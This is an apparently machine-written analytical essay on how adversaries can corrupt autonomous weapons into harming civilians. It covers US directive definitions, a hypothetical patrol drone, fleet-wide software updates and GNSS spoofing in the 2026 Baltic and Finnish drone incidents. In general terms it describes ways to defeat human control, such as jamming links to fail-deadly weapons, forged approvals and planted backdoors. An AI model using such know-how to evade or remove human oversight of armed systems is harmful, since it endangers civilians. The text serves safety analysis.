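# Robustness of autonomous systems against corruption that turns them on civilians

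## What counts as corruption of an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, works out what to do and does it without a person directing each step. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars and some weapons. Armed forces restrict such weapons to a list of permitted targets and an area of operation, and often require a person to approve each strike. Corruption is a change that an adversary causes in an autonomous system's inputs, learned model, commands, software or goals, so that the system acts against its authorised purpose. A system is compromised once the change has taken effect. The most serious result is an attack on civilians by a weapon built to spare them.

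Weapons also kill the wrong people without an adversary's interference, when parts break, programmers make mistakes, or commanders give criminal orders. The remedies differ by cause, and much confusion about how safe autonomous systems are comes from treating all these cases as the same.

### The patrol drone

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose an army guards a fuel depot with an armed drone. A public road runs past the depot, and a market town lies three kilometres to the east. The drone carries a daylight camera, a heat camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, two small guided missiles and a radio link to an operator at the depot. Its computer runs a classifier, a program that has learned from example images to label objects. The rules allow attacks only on armed vehicles and fighters that approach the depot inside a marked zone.

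The drone has two modes. In approval mode, it fires only at a target the operator has selected. In supervised mode, it selects targets itself, but the operator can call off an attack.

One evening a pickup truck leaves the road and heads for the depot. The engagement runs through six stages:

1. Sensing. The cameras record a warm, moving shape and the people in it.
2. Locating itself. The receiver computes the drone's position, and from that the software works out where the truck is on the map: inside the zone.
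3. Recognising objects. The classifier labels the truck "armed vehicle" and attaches a confidence score.
4. Choosing an action. A planning program compares the options, which are to keep watching, to alert the guards or to strike, and settles on a strike.
5. Obtaining authority. In approval mode the drone transmits the image, the map position and a request, and waits for the operator's signed reply. In supervised mode it announces the strike and proceeds unless the operator objects.
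6. Acting. The drone releases a missile, which for some seconds the operator can still steer away.

Each stage uses the previous stage's result without checking it. The classifier may correctly identify a machine gun on the truck, but the strike may still kill shoppers if the computed position is three kilometres off. The operator is a partial exception, since a person can notice that something looks odd. But the operator sees only the picture and map that the drone supplies, so false information introduced early reaches the operator too.

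The operator's role as a check can change. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, describes a shift from current practice, in which humans initiate actions, to future systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

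### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The distinction between the drone's two modes follows the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on the subject. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has since ordered the department to update that policy. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A system that needs no further input before it fires is autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and rank candidates and guide the missile, as long as a person chooses the target.

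A specific group means something like one particular column of tanks, not a type of tank. An operator who tells the patrol drone to hit any armed truck on the road has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, so the drone is acting autonomously.

For some weapons, the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous depends more on procedure than on hardware. Semi-autonomous weapons include homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch. The crew relies on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view, but the missile is physically able to hit something nobody chose. So is the patrol drone in approval mode. A software setting separates it from a machine that picks its own targets, and an adversary can change software settings.

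*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the "standard view" and attributes versions of it to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaigners and much of the scholarship. It argues that the view is too broad because it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines, some of them decades old. The directive exempts mines from its rules, though its definition would fit them. A United Nations expert group agreed on similar wording for *lethal* systems in a report it adopted on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Lundgren and Wood think this wording is also too broad, since an interceptor built to destroy missiles can kill people with falling debris. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) claims that no one can agree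 on what the term means.

A broad definition of autonomous systems does little harm to the study of corruption. A heat-seeking missile has no learned model to tamper with, but an adversary can falsify its input.

### Civilians and prohibited actions

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, includes the rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. The parties must also avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that these duties already apply to autonomous weapons, although states have not agreed on a treaty specifically for these weapons.

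The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but never ratified, defines a civilian as, roughly, anyone who does not belong to the armed forces of a party to the conflict. A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

A camera can detect little of what makes someone a civilian. A farmer with a hunting rifle is a civilian, and a fighter in a football shirt may not be. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises the ICRC's account, in which autonomous weapons detect traits such as heat, movement, shape or speed and compare them with a stored target profile. The profile is a proxy for the legal category and never matches it exactly, so an adversary can get a drone to attack a civilian by making the civilian match the profile.

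A prohibited action is one that the law, the rules of engagement or the design forbids. The rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when its members may fire, and they are often stricter than the law. For the patrol drone, shooting the farmer violates the law. Shooting an enemy fighter outside the marked zone may be lawful but still violate the rules of engagement. Releasing a missile in approval mode without a signed reply violates the design, whoever the target is.

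### Failure and unintended engagement

The Department of Defense directive defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed". Its list of possible causes includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, poor communications and unforeseen battlefield situations. It also includes enemy cyber-attack, infiltration of the supply chain, decoys, jamming (drowning out real signals) and spoofing (sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real). The 2012 version of the directive had nearly the same list, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time.

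An unintended engagement is a use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Unintended engagements and prohibited actions overlap but are not the same. If the operator selects the first truck in an enemy column and the missile hits the second, the engagement is unintended, even though no law protected the second truck. An operator who deliberately sends the missile into a wedding party commits a prohibited act, but the engagement is intended.

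In its review of the 2023 text, Human Rights Watch criticised a change in this definition from force "resulting in damage" to unintended persons or objects, the 2012 wording, to force "against" them. It reads the new wording as narrower, leaving out, for example, damage to infrastructure that later harms civilians. A defence official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. The objection looks weaker in light of the definition's clause on collateral damage, which Human Rights Watch does not quote and which still covers excessive harm to things nobody aimed at.

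A second deletion is more relevant to corruption. The 2012 directive required systems to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements or let unauthorised people take control of the weapon. The matching sentence in the 2023 directive mentions neither outcome. Designers must still provide anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to what interference by unauthorised parties could cause, but the directive no longer explicitly mentions loss of control as a harm in its own right. A system can fail in this way without an unintended engagement, as when an enemy takes over a patrol drone and lands it intact in a field, and its owners lose the two missiles it carried.

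### Malfunction, misuse and flawed training

The directive's mixed list makes sense for an authority that wants fewer wrongful strikes from any cause. It is less helpful for judging robustness, because almost every wrong result an adversary can produce can also happen by accident.

| Stage | Corruption | A similar result with no adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A decoy imitates a military vehicle | Glare or dirt distorts the image |
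| Locating itself | Spoofing shifts the computed position | A faulty receiver shifts it |
| Recognising objects | Tampered training images teach the classifier a false label | The training images included too few farm trucks |
| Choosing an action | An intruder rewrites the mission's goals | A coding error reverses two priorities |
| Obtaining authority | A forged message grants approval | The operator confirms the wrong request |
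| Acting | Altered software ignores the order to abort | A control fin sticks |

A malfunction is a fault that no adversary caused. In practice, it differs from corruption in how likely safeguards are to fail together. Suppose that the drone's two cameras each lead to a false "armed vehicle" label once in a thousand sightings of a farm truck, and that their errors are independent. Both then err together once in a million sightings (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). If an adversary finds a disguise that works on both cameras, the errors are no longer independent, and they recur every time the adversary uses the disguise until somebody notices. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault or attack defeats several safeguards, or several systems, at once. Failure rates from ordinary operation are of very little use in predicting such failures.

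Misuse is an unlawful order from the legitimate operator. It differs from corruption because the machine does what its rightful controllers tell it to do. The directive therefore requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to comply with the law of war. One could argue that misuse is also corruption, since no commander has the authority to order an attack on civilians and a drone that obeys is acting against any purpose that could be authorised. But then every war crime committed with a drone would be corruption, and the word would stop being useful to the people who design safeguards.

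A strike that killed three civilians in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region on 6 July 2026 shows why it matters what counts as corruption. Outlook India, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators directed a drone to a petrol station, where software appears to have selected the specific target, probably propane tanks. Investigators drew these conclusions from recovered wreckage, and the account mentions no tampering. If the strike violated the rule of distinction, the violation began with the people who chose a petrol station, and no defence against hackers would have prevented it.

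Flawed training is harder to classify. A learned system can misbehave because training rewarded the wrong thing, even if every part works, its orders are lawful and no adversary is involved. If designers train the planning program in simulation and score it on how few intruders reach the depot, it may learn to treat anyone who runs as an intruder. The directive touches on this possibility by requiring testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". An adversary who learns of such a flaw can use it to corrupt the system by arranging for civilians to run. It can also be difficult to tell an accidental flaw from a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone planted in a model or program to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. The drone may behave identically in both cases, and only the history of the training data would show which it was.

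The patrol drone's model at least stays fixed after delivery. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that kept learning in the field almost certainly could not pass the testing required for military use.

### Three hard cases

*A decoy deceives a sound system.* Enemy soldiers park a dummy military vehicle beside a farmhouse inside the marked zone. The cameras work, the classifier labels the object as its designers would wish, the operator agrees, and the missile kills the family indoors. No component has changed, but this is still corruption because the adversary changed the inputs and so made the drone act against its purpose. The directive's phrase "as intended or designed" also covers this case, since the drone performed as designed but not as intended. To some extent, this definition makes every military ruse against an autonomous system a form of corruption. If the dummy stands in an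 empty field, the drone wastes a missile, which is mild corruption but not a prohibited action. The compromise also ends when the dummy is gone, whereas a tampered model stays tampered. If the dummy would have deceived a careful human pilot with the same view, the strike is not evidence that the drone is less robust than the pilot.

Suppose a technician with a valid password adds the town's ambulances to a drone's list of permitted targets. The password gives the technician access to the file, but only the chain of command can decide what belongs in it, so the technician is an adversary and the edit is corruption. The same entry would be misuse if the commander had ordered it, and human error if a tired clerk had pasted in the wrong row. Inspecting the drone could not distinguish these cases, because all three produce the same file and the same strike. The list may not even be on the drone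 when the edit happens. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That definition fits this case well because the part the technician corrupted may be a database in an office.

Suppose an enemy jammer blocks a drone's satellite navigation. The drone falls back on estimating its position from its own motion, and the estimate drifts until the software places the drone inside the marked zone when it is over the town market. There it fires on a truck. The enemy sent no false signal and may have wanted only to hide its own troops. The case still counts as corruption, because removing an input is a way of changing it and the definition depends on what the adversary caused, whatever its aim. But the designers share the blame. The directive requires a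 weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to break it off or seek further input from the operator. If the drone had stopped firing once its position became doubtful, the same jamming would only have ruined its patrol. If the jammer had belonged to the drone's own army, there would be no adversary, and the deaths in the market would count as an accident.

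## How far the harm can go

The results of corrupting an armed machine can range from a grounded drone to a massacre. The table below ranks the outcomes by how much the adversary has to control, using the drone that guards the fuel depot as an example.

| Outcome | In the patrol drone's case | What the adversary must control |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | It does not fly, see or fire | Any one part that the drone cannot do without |
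| Leaving the permitted area | It flies or drifts out of the marked zone | Its computed position, its route or its map |
| Striking the wrong object by mistake | It fires on a passing farm truck | One input or label, at a moment when the drone is ready to fire |
| Striking civilians whom the adversary chose | It fires on the market at a busy hour | Place, time and label together, plus the operator's approval or silence |
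| The same across a fleet | Every drone of the type does so | Something that all the drones share, such as a software update |

The table ranks difficulty more reliably than harm, which follows the ranking only loosely. A drone whose motors stop may fall on the road, and an air-defence battery that stops working leaves the people it was protecting exposed. A mistaken strike on a full bus may kill more people than a deliberate strike on one chosen victim.

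The later outcomes are harder to bring about because the rest of the machine has to keep working. An adversary who wants to disable the patrol drone can ruin whichever part is easiest to reach, in almost any way. To make it fire on a farm truck, the adversary must falsify one input while leaving the cameras, the planning program and the missile working, and a truck has to be there at the time. To aim it at the market, the adversary must also know where the shoppers will be and shift the computed position by the right distance in the right direction.

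Aiming a drone at the market can be much harder than spoiling its work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker has an independent 1/2 chance of corrupting each of the drone's position, its labels and its operator's approval. Corrupting at least one is enough to spoil the drone's work, and the chance of that is 7/8 (1 − 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2). Aiming the drone at the market requires corrupting all three, and the chance of that is 1/8. In supervised mode the drone needs no approval, so the chance of aiming it rises to 1/4 if the operator does not object in time. If a single breach of the central computer exposes all three, the attacker is as likely to succeed at aiming the drone as at disabling it.

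An attack on a fleet multiplies the effect of corrupting one machine. The attacker needs access to something the drones share, and the change has to stay hidden until it has spread, because one alert technician can warn every base. The change also has to work wherever the drones are stationed. A false map that sends a drone over the market near one depot does nothing at a depot 400 kilometres away, so an attacker who wants to affect many drones will usually have to give up some control over who is harmed.

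### Damage before a human regains control

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) argues that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on what he calls its damage potential, the damage it can do before a human regains control. This potential is the same whether a hacker, a coding error or unusual weather caused the failure.

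How far the harm can go depends on the weapon's inherent hazard, the time between the failure and its correction, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition on board and the distance the weapon can cover. Inherent hazard means how heavily the weapon is armed and what it is built to attack. A weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. An intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs can do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

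Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars. He supposes that all four use the same seeker and targeting program, and that the program begins to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

- The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has already picked. It hits something wrong only if the object is in the seeker's view during that short time, and the crew can decline to launch another.
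- The Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a radar and then dives into it, can search for more than two and a half hours. It is therefore more likely to meet a wrong target, though it can hit only one.
- A hypothetical drone that asks an operator to approve each strike might waste one missile before the operator noticed and refused the next.
- The same drone without the operator could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and go on firing until it was empty.

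The error is the same in all four cases, but the harm differs because the weapons differ in how long and how widely they can search, how many targets they can hit and whether a human approves each strike. Scharre likens the approving operator to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. Because the operator approves each engagement separately, one failure does not lead to many. Approval does not prevent the first failure, as happened in 2003 when American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft.

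The time to correction also depends on what the weapon does when it loses its radio link. Scharre distinguishes a weapon that then attacks only targets a human has already approved (fail-safe), one that may also defend itself with limited force (fail-dangerous) and one that may attack new targets as it finds them (fail-deadly). An adversary can remove human control of a fail-deadly weapon by jamming its link, without altering its software. Scharre calls it a strange choice to build a drone without a radio link, as some designers might do to make it harder to hack. Malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and the owner can no longer call the drone back.

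An autonomous weapon that stops responding to its operator can do harm even without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog. An armed patrol drone that circles a depot and ignores its operator closes the nearby road to everyone, much as a minefield would.

Scharre's measure is appealing because an army can work out most of it without guessing how likely an attack is. The army knows how many missiles its drone carries and how far the drone flies. The time to correction is the weak point, because it depends on when somebody notices the problem. A drone that fires on everything in sight will alarm its owners within minutes. But if a drone hits one wrong farmhouse a month, its owners may attribute each strike to ordinary error and take months to correct the problem.

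### One drone and two hundred

If a corrupted drone engages a target every 10 minutes and its operators stop it after 30 minutes, it makes 3 engagements, provided it carries enough missiles. If 200 drones have installed the same corrupted update and their operators take equally long, the total is 600. In general, the number of engagements per drone is the time until someone stops it divided by the time between engagements, rounded down, but no more than the number of missiles it carries. The total is that number multiplied by the number of affected drones.

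Scharre treats a fleet separately because identical systems share their flaws. One soldier's mistake can kill many, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

The average number of wrongful engagements doesn't show this difference. An army of 200 drones, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption in a year, should expect 0.6 wrongful engagements a year at three per corrupted drone (200 × 1/1,000 × 3). The chance that two or more drones go wrong in the same year is below 2 per cent. A second army of the same size, whose only risk is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone corrupts the shared update, has the same average (1/1,000 × 600), but a corrupted update would cause 600 wrongful engagements in a single year.

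Each term in the calculation is something a designer can change. The figures below are counts of engagements that could hit a town. They start from drones that carry at least three missiles and have a town within reach of every post.

| Design choice | Engagements |
|---|---|
| None of the limits below | 600 |
| Ammunition: each drone carries two missiles | 400 |
| Differing software: half the drones run a separately written program that the update does not affect | 300 |
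| Time limit: each drone disarms after 15 minutes unless the depot renews its permission | 200 |
| Range: only 50 of the 200 drones can reach a town | 150 |
| All four together | 25 |

Limits can overlap, so their effects do not simply multiply. A drone that disarms after its first shot is no safer with two missiles than with four. Software cannot add a missile to an empty rack or fuel to a small tank, but an adversary who can rewrite the targeting may also be able to rewrite a timer or block recall, unless the designers have put those functions in a separate device. Scharre warns of a breach that both starts the wrongful engagements and prevents the operators from stopping them. In that case the 30-minute limit no longer applies, and only ammunition, fuel and reach limit the harm. Drones with four missiles each would then make 800 engagements.

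All these limits have drawbacks. A drone with two missiles and a short range defends less well against real attackers, and an army that runs two programs has to test and maintain both. Armies therefore always have a reason to buy large numbers of one type of system, all running the same program.

Shared update channels can reach far more than 200 machines. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, describes a Russian volunteer group that replaces the factory software on Chinese consumer drones to make them more useful in the war in Ukraine. By August 2024, more than 400 service centres were installing the replacement software from laptops that apparently received new versions from the group's servers. By the end of May 2025, the group claimed to have converted 250,000 drones. Outsiders cannot verify that number, and the analyst Sam Bendett questioned an earlier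 claim of 90,000. These drones are ordinary quadcopters that do not choose their own targets, but autonomous weapons updated this way would also depend on one source of software.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The 30-minute figure in the calculation depends on the operators soon understanding what has gone wrong. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) gives reasons to doubt that they will. It builds on the work of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied disasters in nuclear plants and other hazardous industries. In a complex system, many parts affect one another through shared connections, so when something fails it is unclear which part caused the failure. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so a failure in one passes straight to the next. Perrow's theory of normal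 accidents holds that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however carefully people design and run it.

His standard case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. UNIDIR notes that the operators did not believe some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave. According to Scharre, they took eight minutes to find that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to find that another valve was stuck open. A drone that engages every 10 minutes could have attacked 14 times in the longer period.

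The patrol drone in supervised mode is tightly coupled, because each stage passes its result to the next unchecked. In approval mode, the wait for the operator's reply adds some slack. But UNIDIR doubts that pairing people with machines is enough by itself, because operators may have a very incomplete picture of what an autonomous weapon is doing and may trust it too readily. Commanders also have aims besides safety, and one who wants to surprise the enemy may order radio silence, which leaves operators unable to watch the weapon or shut it down.

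UNIDIR also argues that backup systems can themselves cause accidents, because they add parts that can fail or interact in unforeseen ways and because they encourage people to take more risks. Using different software within one fleet therefore has risks as well as benefits, since the programs have to exchange positions and targets, and that exchange can go wrong.

The rival high-reliability theory holds that good organisation can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. Its supporters can cite the US Navy's submarine record. According to figures Scharre quotes, the navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, when it introduced a strict safety programme. By 2003 it had lost only one more, which had not been certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many different armed forces could run all their autonomous weapons to this standard. UNIDIR adds that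 a careful crew helps less when the machine operates out of sight.

Any machine with some chance of failing will fail given enough time, so an army needs to know how often accidents will happen, not only that they are inevitable. Scharre concedes that nobody can reliably predict that rate for a complex system. UNIDIR's account of how operators lose track of a failing machine matters more for corruption. At Three Mile Island, a leaky seal, a closed valve and a repair tag that hid a warning light came together by chance. An adversary can arrange such a combination on purpose and time it for when the operators are busiest.

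UNIDIR defines an accident as a failure that harms people the weapon was not meant to harm. It uses the US Department of Defense's definition of failure, which includes enemy cyber-attacks. Under these definitions, if a hacker deliberately steered a drone into a market, the deaths would count as an accident.

### Whether an attacker would redirect a weapon

An adversary who has broken into an enemy's drones would usually do better to ground them than to steer them at civilians. Grounding them is easier, as the ranking of outcomes shows, and brings an immediate military benefit. By steering a drone at civilians, the attacker would commit a war crime and reveal a breach that might otherwise have yielded intelligence for months.

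The few known cases from Russia's drone industry fit this expectation. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that in July 2025 unidentified hackers broke into the servers that distribute the volunteers' software, put false messages on the laptops at the service centres, and then disabled the system. The developers said the drone software itself was intact. Later that month an attack hit the drone manufacturer Gaskar Group, which told a Russian news channel that it was operating normally, according to The Record. Shakirov recalls a similar case from February 2024, when users of another volunteer project could not update their drone controllers. Ukraine's military intelligence service and a group called the IT Army of Ukraine both claimed credit.

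Three incidents in one war are weak evidence about what attackers want. They are also the kind most likely to become public, because a shutdown is easier to notice than a hidden change to the software. The assurance that nobody had altered the drones' software came from its developers, who had examined the versions installed in the week before the attack. It is unclear whether the hackers chose to stop at a shutdown or could not get any further.

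Scharre thinks enemies have strong incentives to turn autonomous weapons on the forces that own them, because this kills the owner's troops as well as depriving it of the weapon. His argument is about attacks on soldiers. For attacks on civilians, the most likely motive is to discredit the owner. If an army's drone kills shoppers in a market, the army may lose the support of its allies and the local population, and its government may withdraw every drone of that type, even though the attacker corrupted only one.

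Such a plan depends on the attacker staying hidden, which is easier because corruption is hard to tell from malfunction or misuse. Few people would believe an army that blamed hackers for a massacre, since an army that had ordered one would have reason to say the same. But if investigators traced the breach, the attacker would be disgraced. A government with a reputation to protect therefore has more to lose from the attempt than a terrorist group that wants civilian deaths anyway and has no drones of its own. A third party might also redirect a weapon to provoke a war between two states already close to one.

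Fear that drones could be redirected can ground a fleet even if no strike occurs. After the breach in July 2025, the Russian developers told operators to disconnect their laptops because they could not rule out that the intruders still had access. Shakirov estimates that each day of the pause could keep 500 to 560 drones from being converted.

The objection is probably right about most attackers, but it does not remove the danger. If 99 of every 100 successful breaches of the update channel in the 200-drone example only grounded the fleet and one redirected it, that one breach would cause 600 wrongful engagements, still an average of six per breach.

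## False position signals

An adversary can redirect a drone without hacking it. The drone computes its position from faint satellite signals, and a transmitter on the ground can drown them out or imitate them. In 2026 dozens of Ukrainian attack drones bound for targets in Russia strayed into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, and officials blamed many of these flights on Russian interference with satellite navigation.

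### Satellite and inertial navigation

The American GPS is the best-known global navigation satellite system (GNSS). A GNSS receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from satellites whose positions it can calculate. Signals from four satellites are enough to work out the receiver's three coordinates and the error of its clock. A radio signal travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny timing error causes a large position error.

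Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure rotation, and the software adds up their readings to estimate how far the drone has moved from a known starting point. Errors in the readings also add up, so a constant accelerometer error b makes the computed position wrong by ½bt² after a time t. An error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Drones therefore usually combine inertial sensors with satellite navigation, using satellite fixes to correct the inertial estimate and the inertial estimate to track position between fixes.

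Jamming prevents the receiver from determining its position. The software can detect this and switch to the inertial sensors, but the position estimate becomes less certain every minute. Some drones instead use a compass and airspeed, which do not measure sideways drift caused by a steady wind.

Spoofing is more dangerous because the receiver keeps reporting a precise but false position. The autopilot then corrects an error that does not exist and steers the drone off course. Experts cited in Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* say false signals can shift a drone's path so gradually that the autopilot does not react. The drone that guards the fuel depot could report its position as accurate to within five metres when it was actually three kilometres away. A rule that confines its fire to the marked zone would then apply to the wrong area.

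### The Baltic and Finnish incidents

The route from Ukraine to Russia's Baltic oil ports runs close to the borders of several NATO members (Hallam, *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*, 2026). The table shows the main incidents of 2026, most of them from the lists in Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) and ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026).

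| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Varėna district, Lithuania | A drone crashes near a lake |
| 25 March | Auvere, Estonia, and Krāslava district, Latvia | One drone hits a power plant's chimney, another crashes near a village |
| Late March and April | Southern and south-eastern Finland | Four drones come down |
| 31 March | Lake Peipus and Hammaste, Estonia | Two drones crash |
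| 7 May | Rezekne, Latvia | A drone hits an empty oil tank |
| 19 May | Near Põltsamaa, Estonia | A Romanian fighter jet shoots down a drone |
| 8 June | Eastern Latvia | A French fighter jet shoots down a drone |
| August | Eastern Latvia | NATO jets shoot down another |
| 11 November | Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia | One drone crosses all three countries |

The drone that hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant may have been heading for the Russian port of Ust-Luga, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. The plant is two kilometres from the Russian border, so a drone need not be far off course to reach it. The strike did not interrupt the electricity supply.

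Accounts differ on the damage in Rezekne, which is nearly 50 kilometres inside Latvia. Meduza reports that one drone struck one empty tank. The Insider's *NATO forces shoot down drone over Latvia for the first time* reports that two drones damaged four empty tanks and started a brief fire. The depot is close to a railway and a large supermarket (Lasi.lv, *Drons varēja pārpratuma dēļ Rēzeknes naftas bāzi uzskatīt par mērķi, spriež eksperts*), but the emergency calls came at about half past three in the morning.

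NATO told Reuters that the shot over Estonia on 19 May was the first its Baltic air mission had fired in the alliance's defence since the three Baltic states joined in 2004 (*Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026). NATO jets also shot down a drone over Lithuania on 15 September. That case does not belong in the table, because the Lithuanian defence minister said investigators still had to find out whose drone it was, according to Bloomberg's *Nato jets shoot down drone that entered Lithuanian airspace from Belarus* (2026).

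Reports of the incidents in the table mention no deaths or injuries. The Insider reports none at Rezekne and, on preliminary information, none from the June shoot-down. Cyprus Mail's *NATO jets scrambled as drone alerts sweep Baltic states* (2026) reports none from the November alerts. But Latvia's defence minister and then its prime minister lost their posts in May over the country's failure to stop the drones.

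By early December, Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in Estonian airspace on 12 separate days. Six came down in Estonia, including the one the Romanian jet destroyed.

### What officials established

Finland published the firmest findings. Its police and border guards concluded in September that all four drones came from Ukraine, that nobody had aimed them at Finland, and that the weather and strong GNSS interference over the eastern Gulf of Finland had helped to divert them. The weather factor was wind, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (2026). Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that each drone carried a few kilograms of explosives. One exploded when it hit trees, and the authorities destroyed the other three in controlled explosions.

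The investigators traced the drones' routes over the Gulf of Finland but not back to the launch sites. Police now describe all four as a fixed-wing type called Vendetta, but MTV Uutiset reported in March that the authorities had identified the one near Kouvola as an AN-196. Demokraatti and Reuters, in their reports on the findings, do not say whether the interference included false signals or only noise.

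Estonia's conclusions are weaker. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports that the shoot-down of 19 May took place amid heavy Russian spoofing and jamming, but this doesn't show that the interference diverted the drone. Herem said that nobody could prove why the November drone changed course. He listed incorrect drone settings, technical faults and Russian air defences, electronic or otherwise, as possible causes of the incursions in general.

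Latvia's defence ministry was more definite about the drone shot down in June, saying that Russian electronic warfare had caused it to enter the country. The Insider notes that the ministry did not say who had launched the drone or what type it was. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge the claim.

### The claim that Russia steered the drones

Ukraine goes further and accuses Russia of deliberately sending the drones into NATO countries. A spokesman for its foreign ministry told Reuters in May that Kyiv had intelligence to this effect, though the article describes none of it. Lithuania's foreign minister also said that Russia was doing it deliberately, according to Newswav's *Europe's risk from Ukrainian drones* (2026), but the president's foreign policy adviser told Reuters only that this was possible.

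*Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, says that navigation errors caused by electronic disruption are the more plausible explanation in most cases, and that claims of a systematic Russian takeover are probably exaggerated. A senior Swedish military source instead told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flies its drones close to the Baltic border because Russia will not risk firing into NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. Herem sees no reason to doubt the denial, but he confirms that Russia avoids firing towards Estonia, so Ukraine does have an incentive to fly there. Russia claims that the Baltic states let Ukraine use their airspace, which they and Ukraine deny.

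Simple disruption explains most of what is known. Noise is enough to make a drone drift, whereas steering it to a chosen place requires that it accept a false position and have no other way to notice the error. Most of the drones came down in fields, lakes and woods or flew out again, which looks more like drift than deliberate steering. The small share that crossed the border also suggests drift. Herem says that thousands of drones attacked Russian targets near Estonia over the period, and even if that means only 2,000, the 39 that crossed are less than 2 per cent. However, 39 is a minimum, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. A low share also doesn't rule out deliberate steering, since an adversary who wanted to hide it would not do it often.

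Russia may also jam signals to protect its ports and accept that some drones will cross the border as a result. This would still be corruption, which does not depend on the adversary's aim, even though it would be neither an accident nor steering. Proof of steering would require recordings of false signals or navigation logs from the wreckage that show a consistent shift towards one place.

Another Konrad Adenauer Foundation analysis quotes the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that Russia collects downed Ukrainian drones, repairs or copies them, and may use them for provocations in Europe. The wreckage of such a drone could be mistaken for that of a stray Ukrainian one, even though Russian operators had chosen its destination.

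### How autonomous the drones were

These were mostly one-way attack drones, which explode on impact. Herem describes how people programme the route in advance to account for terrain and likely air defences. A drone that flies such a route to fixed coordinates needs no operator on the way, but it does not choose its target. Under the US directive on autonomous weapons, it is semi-autonomous.

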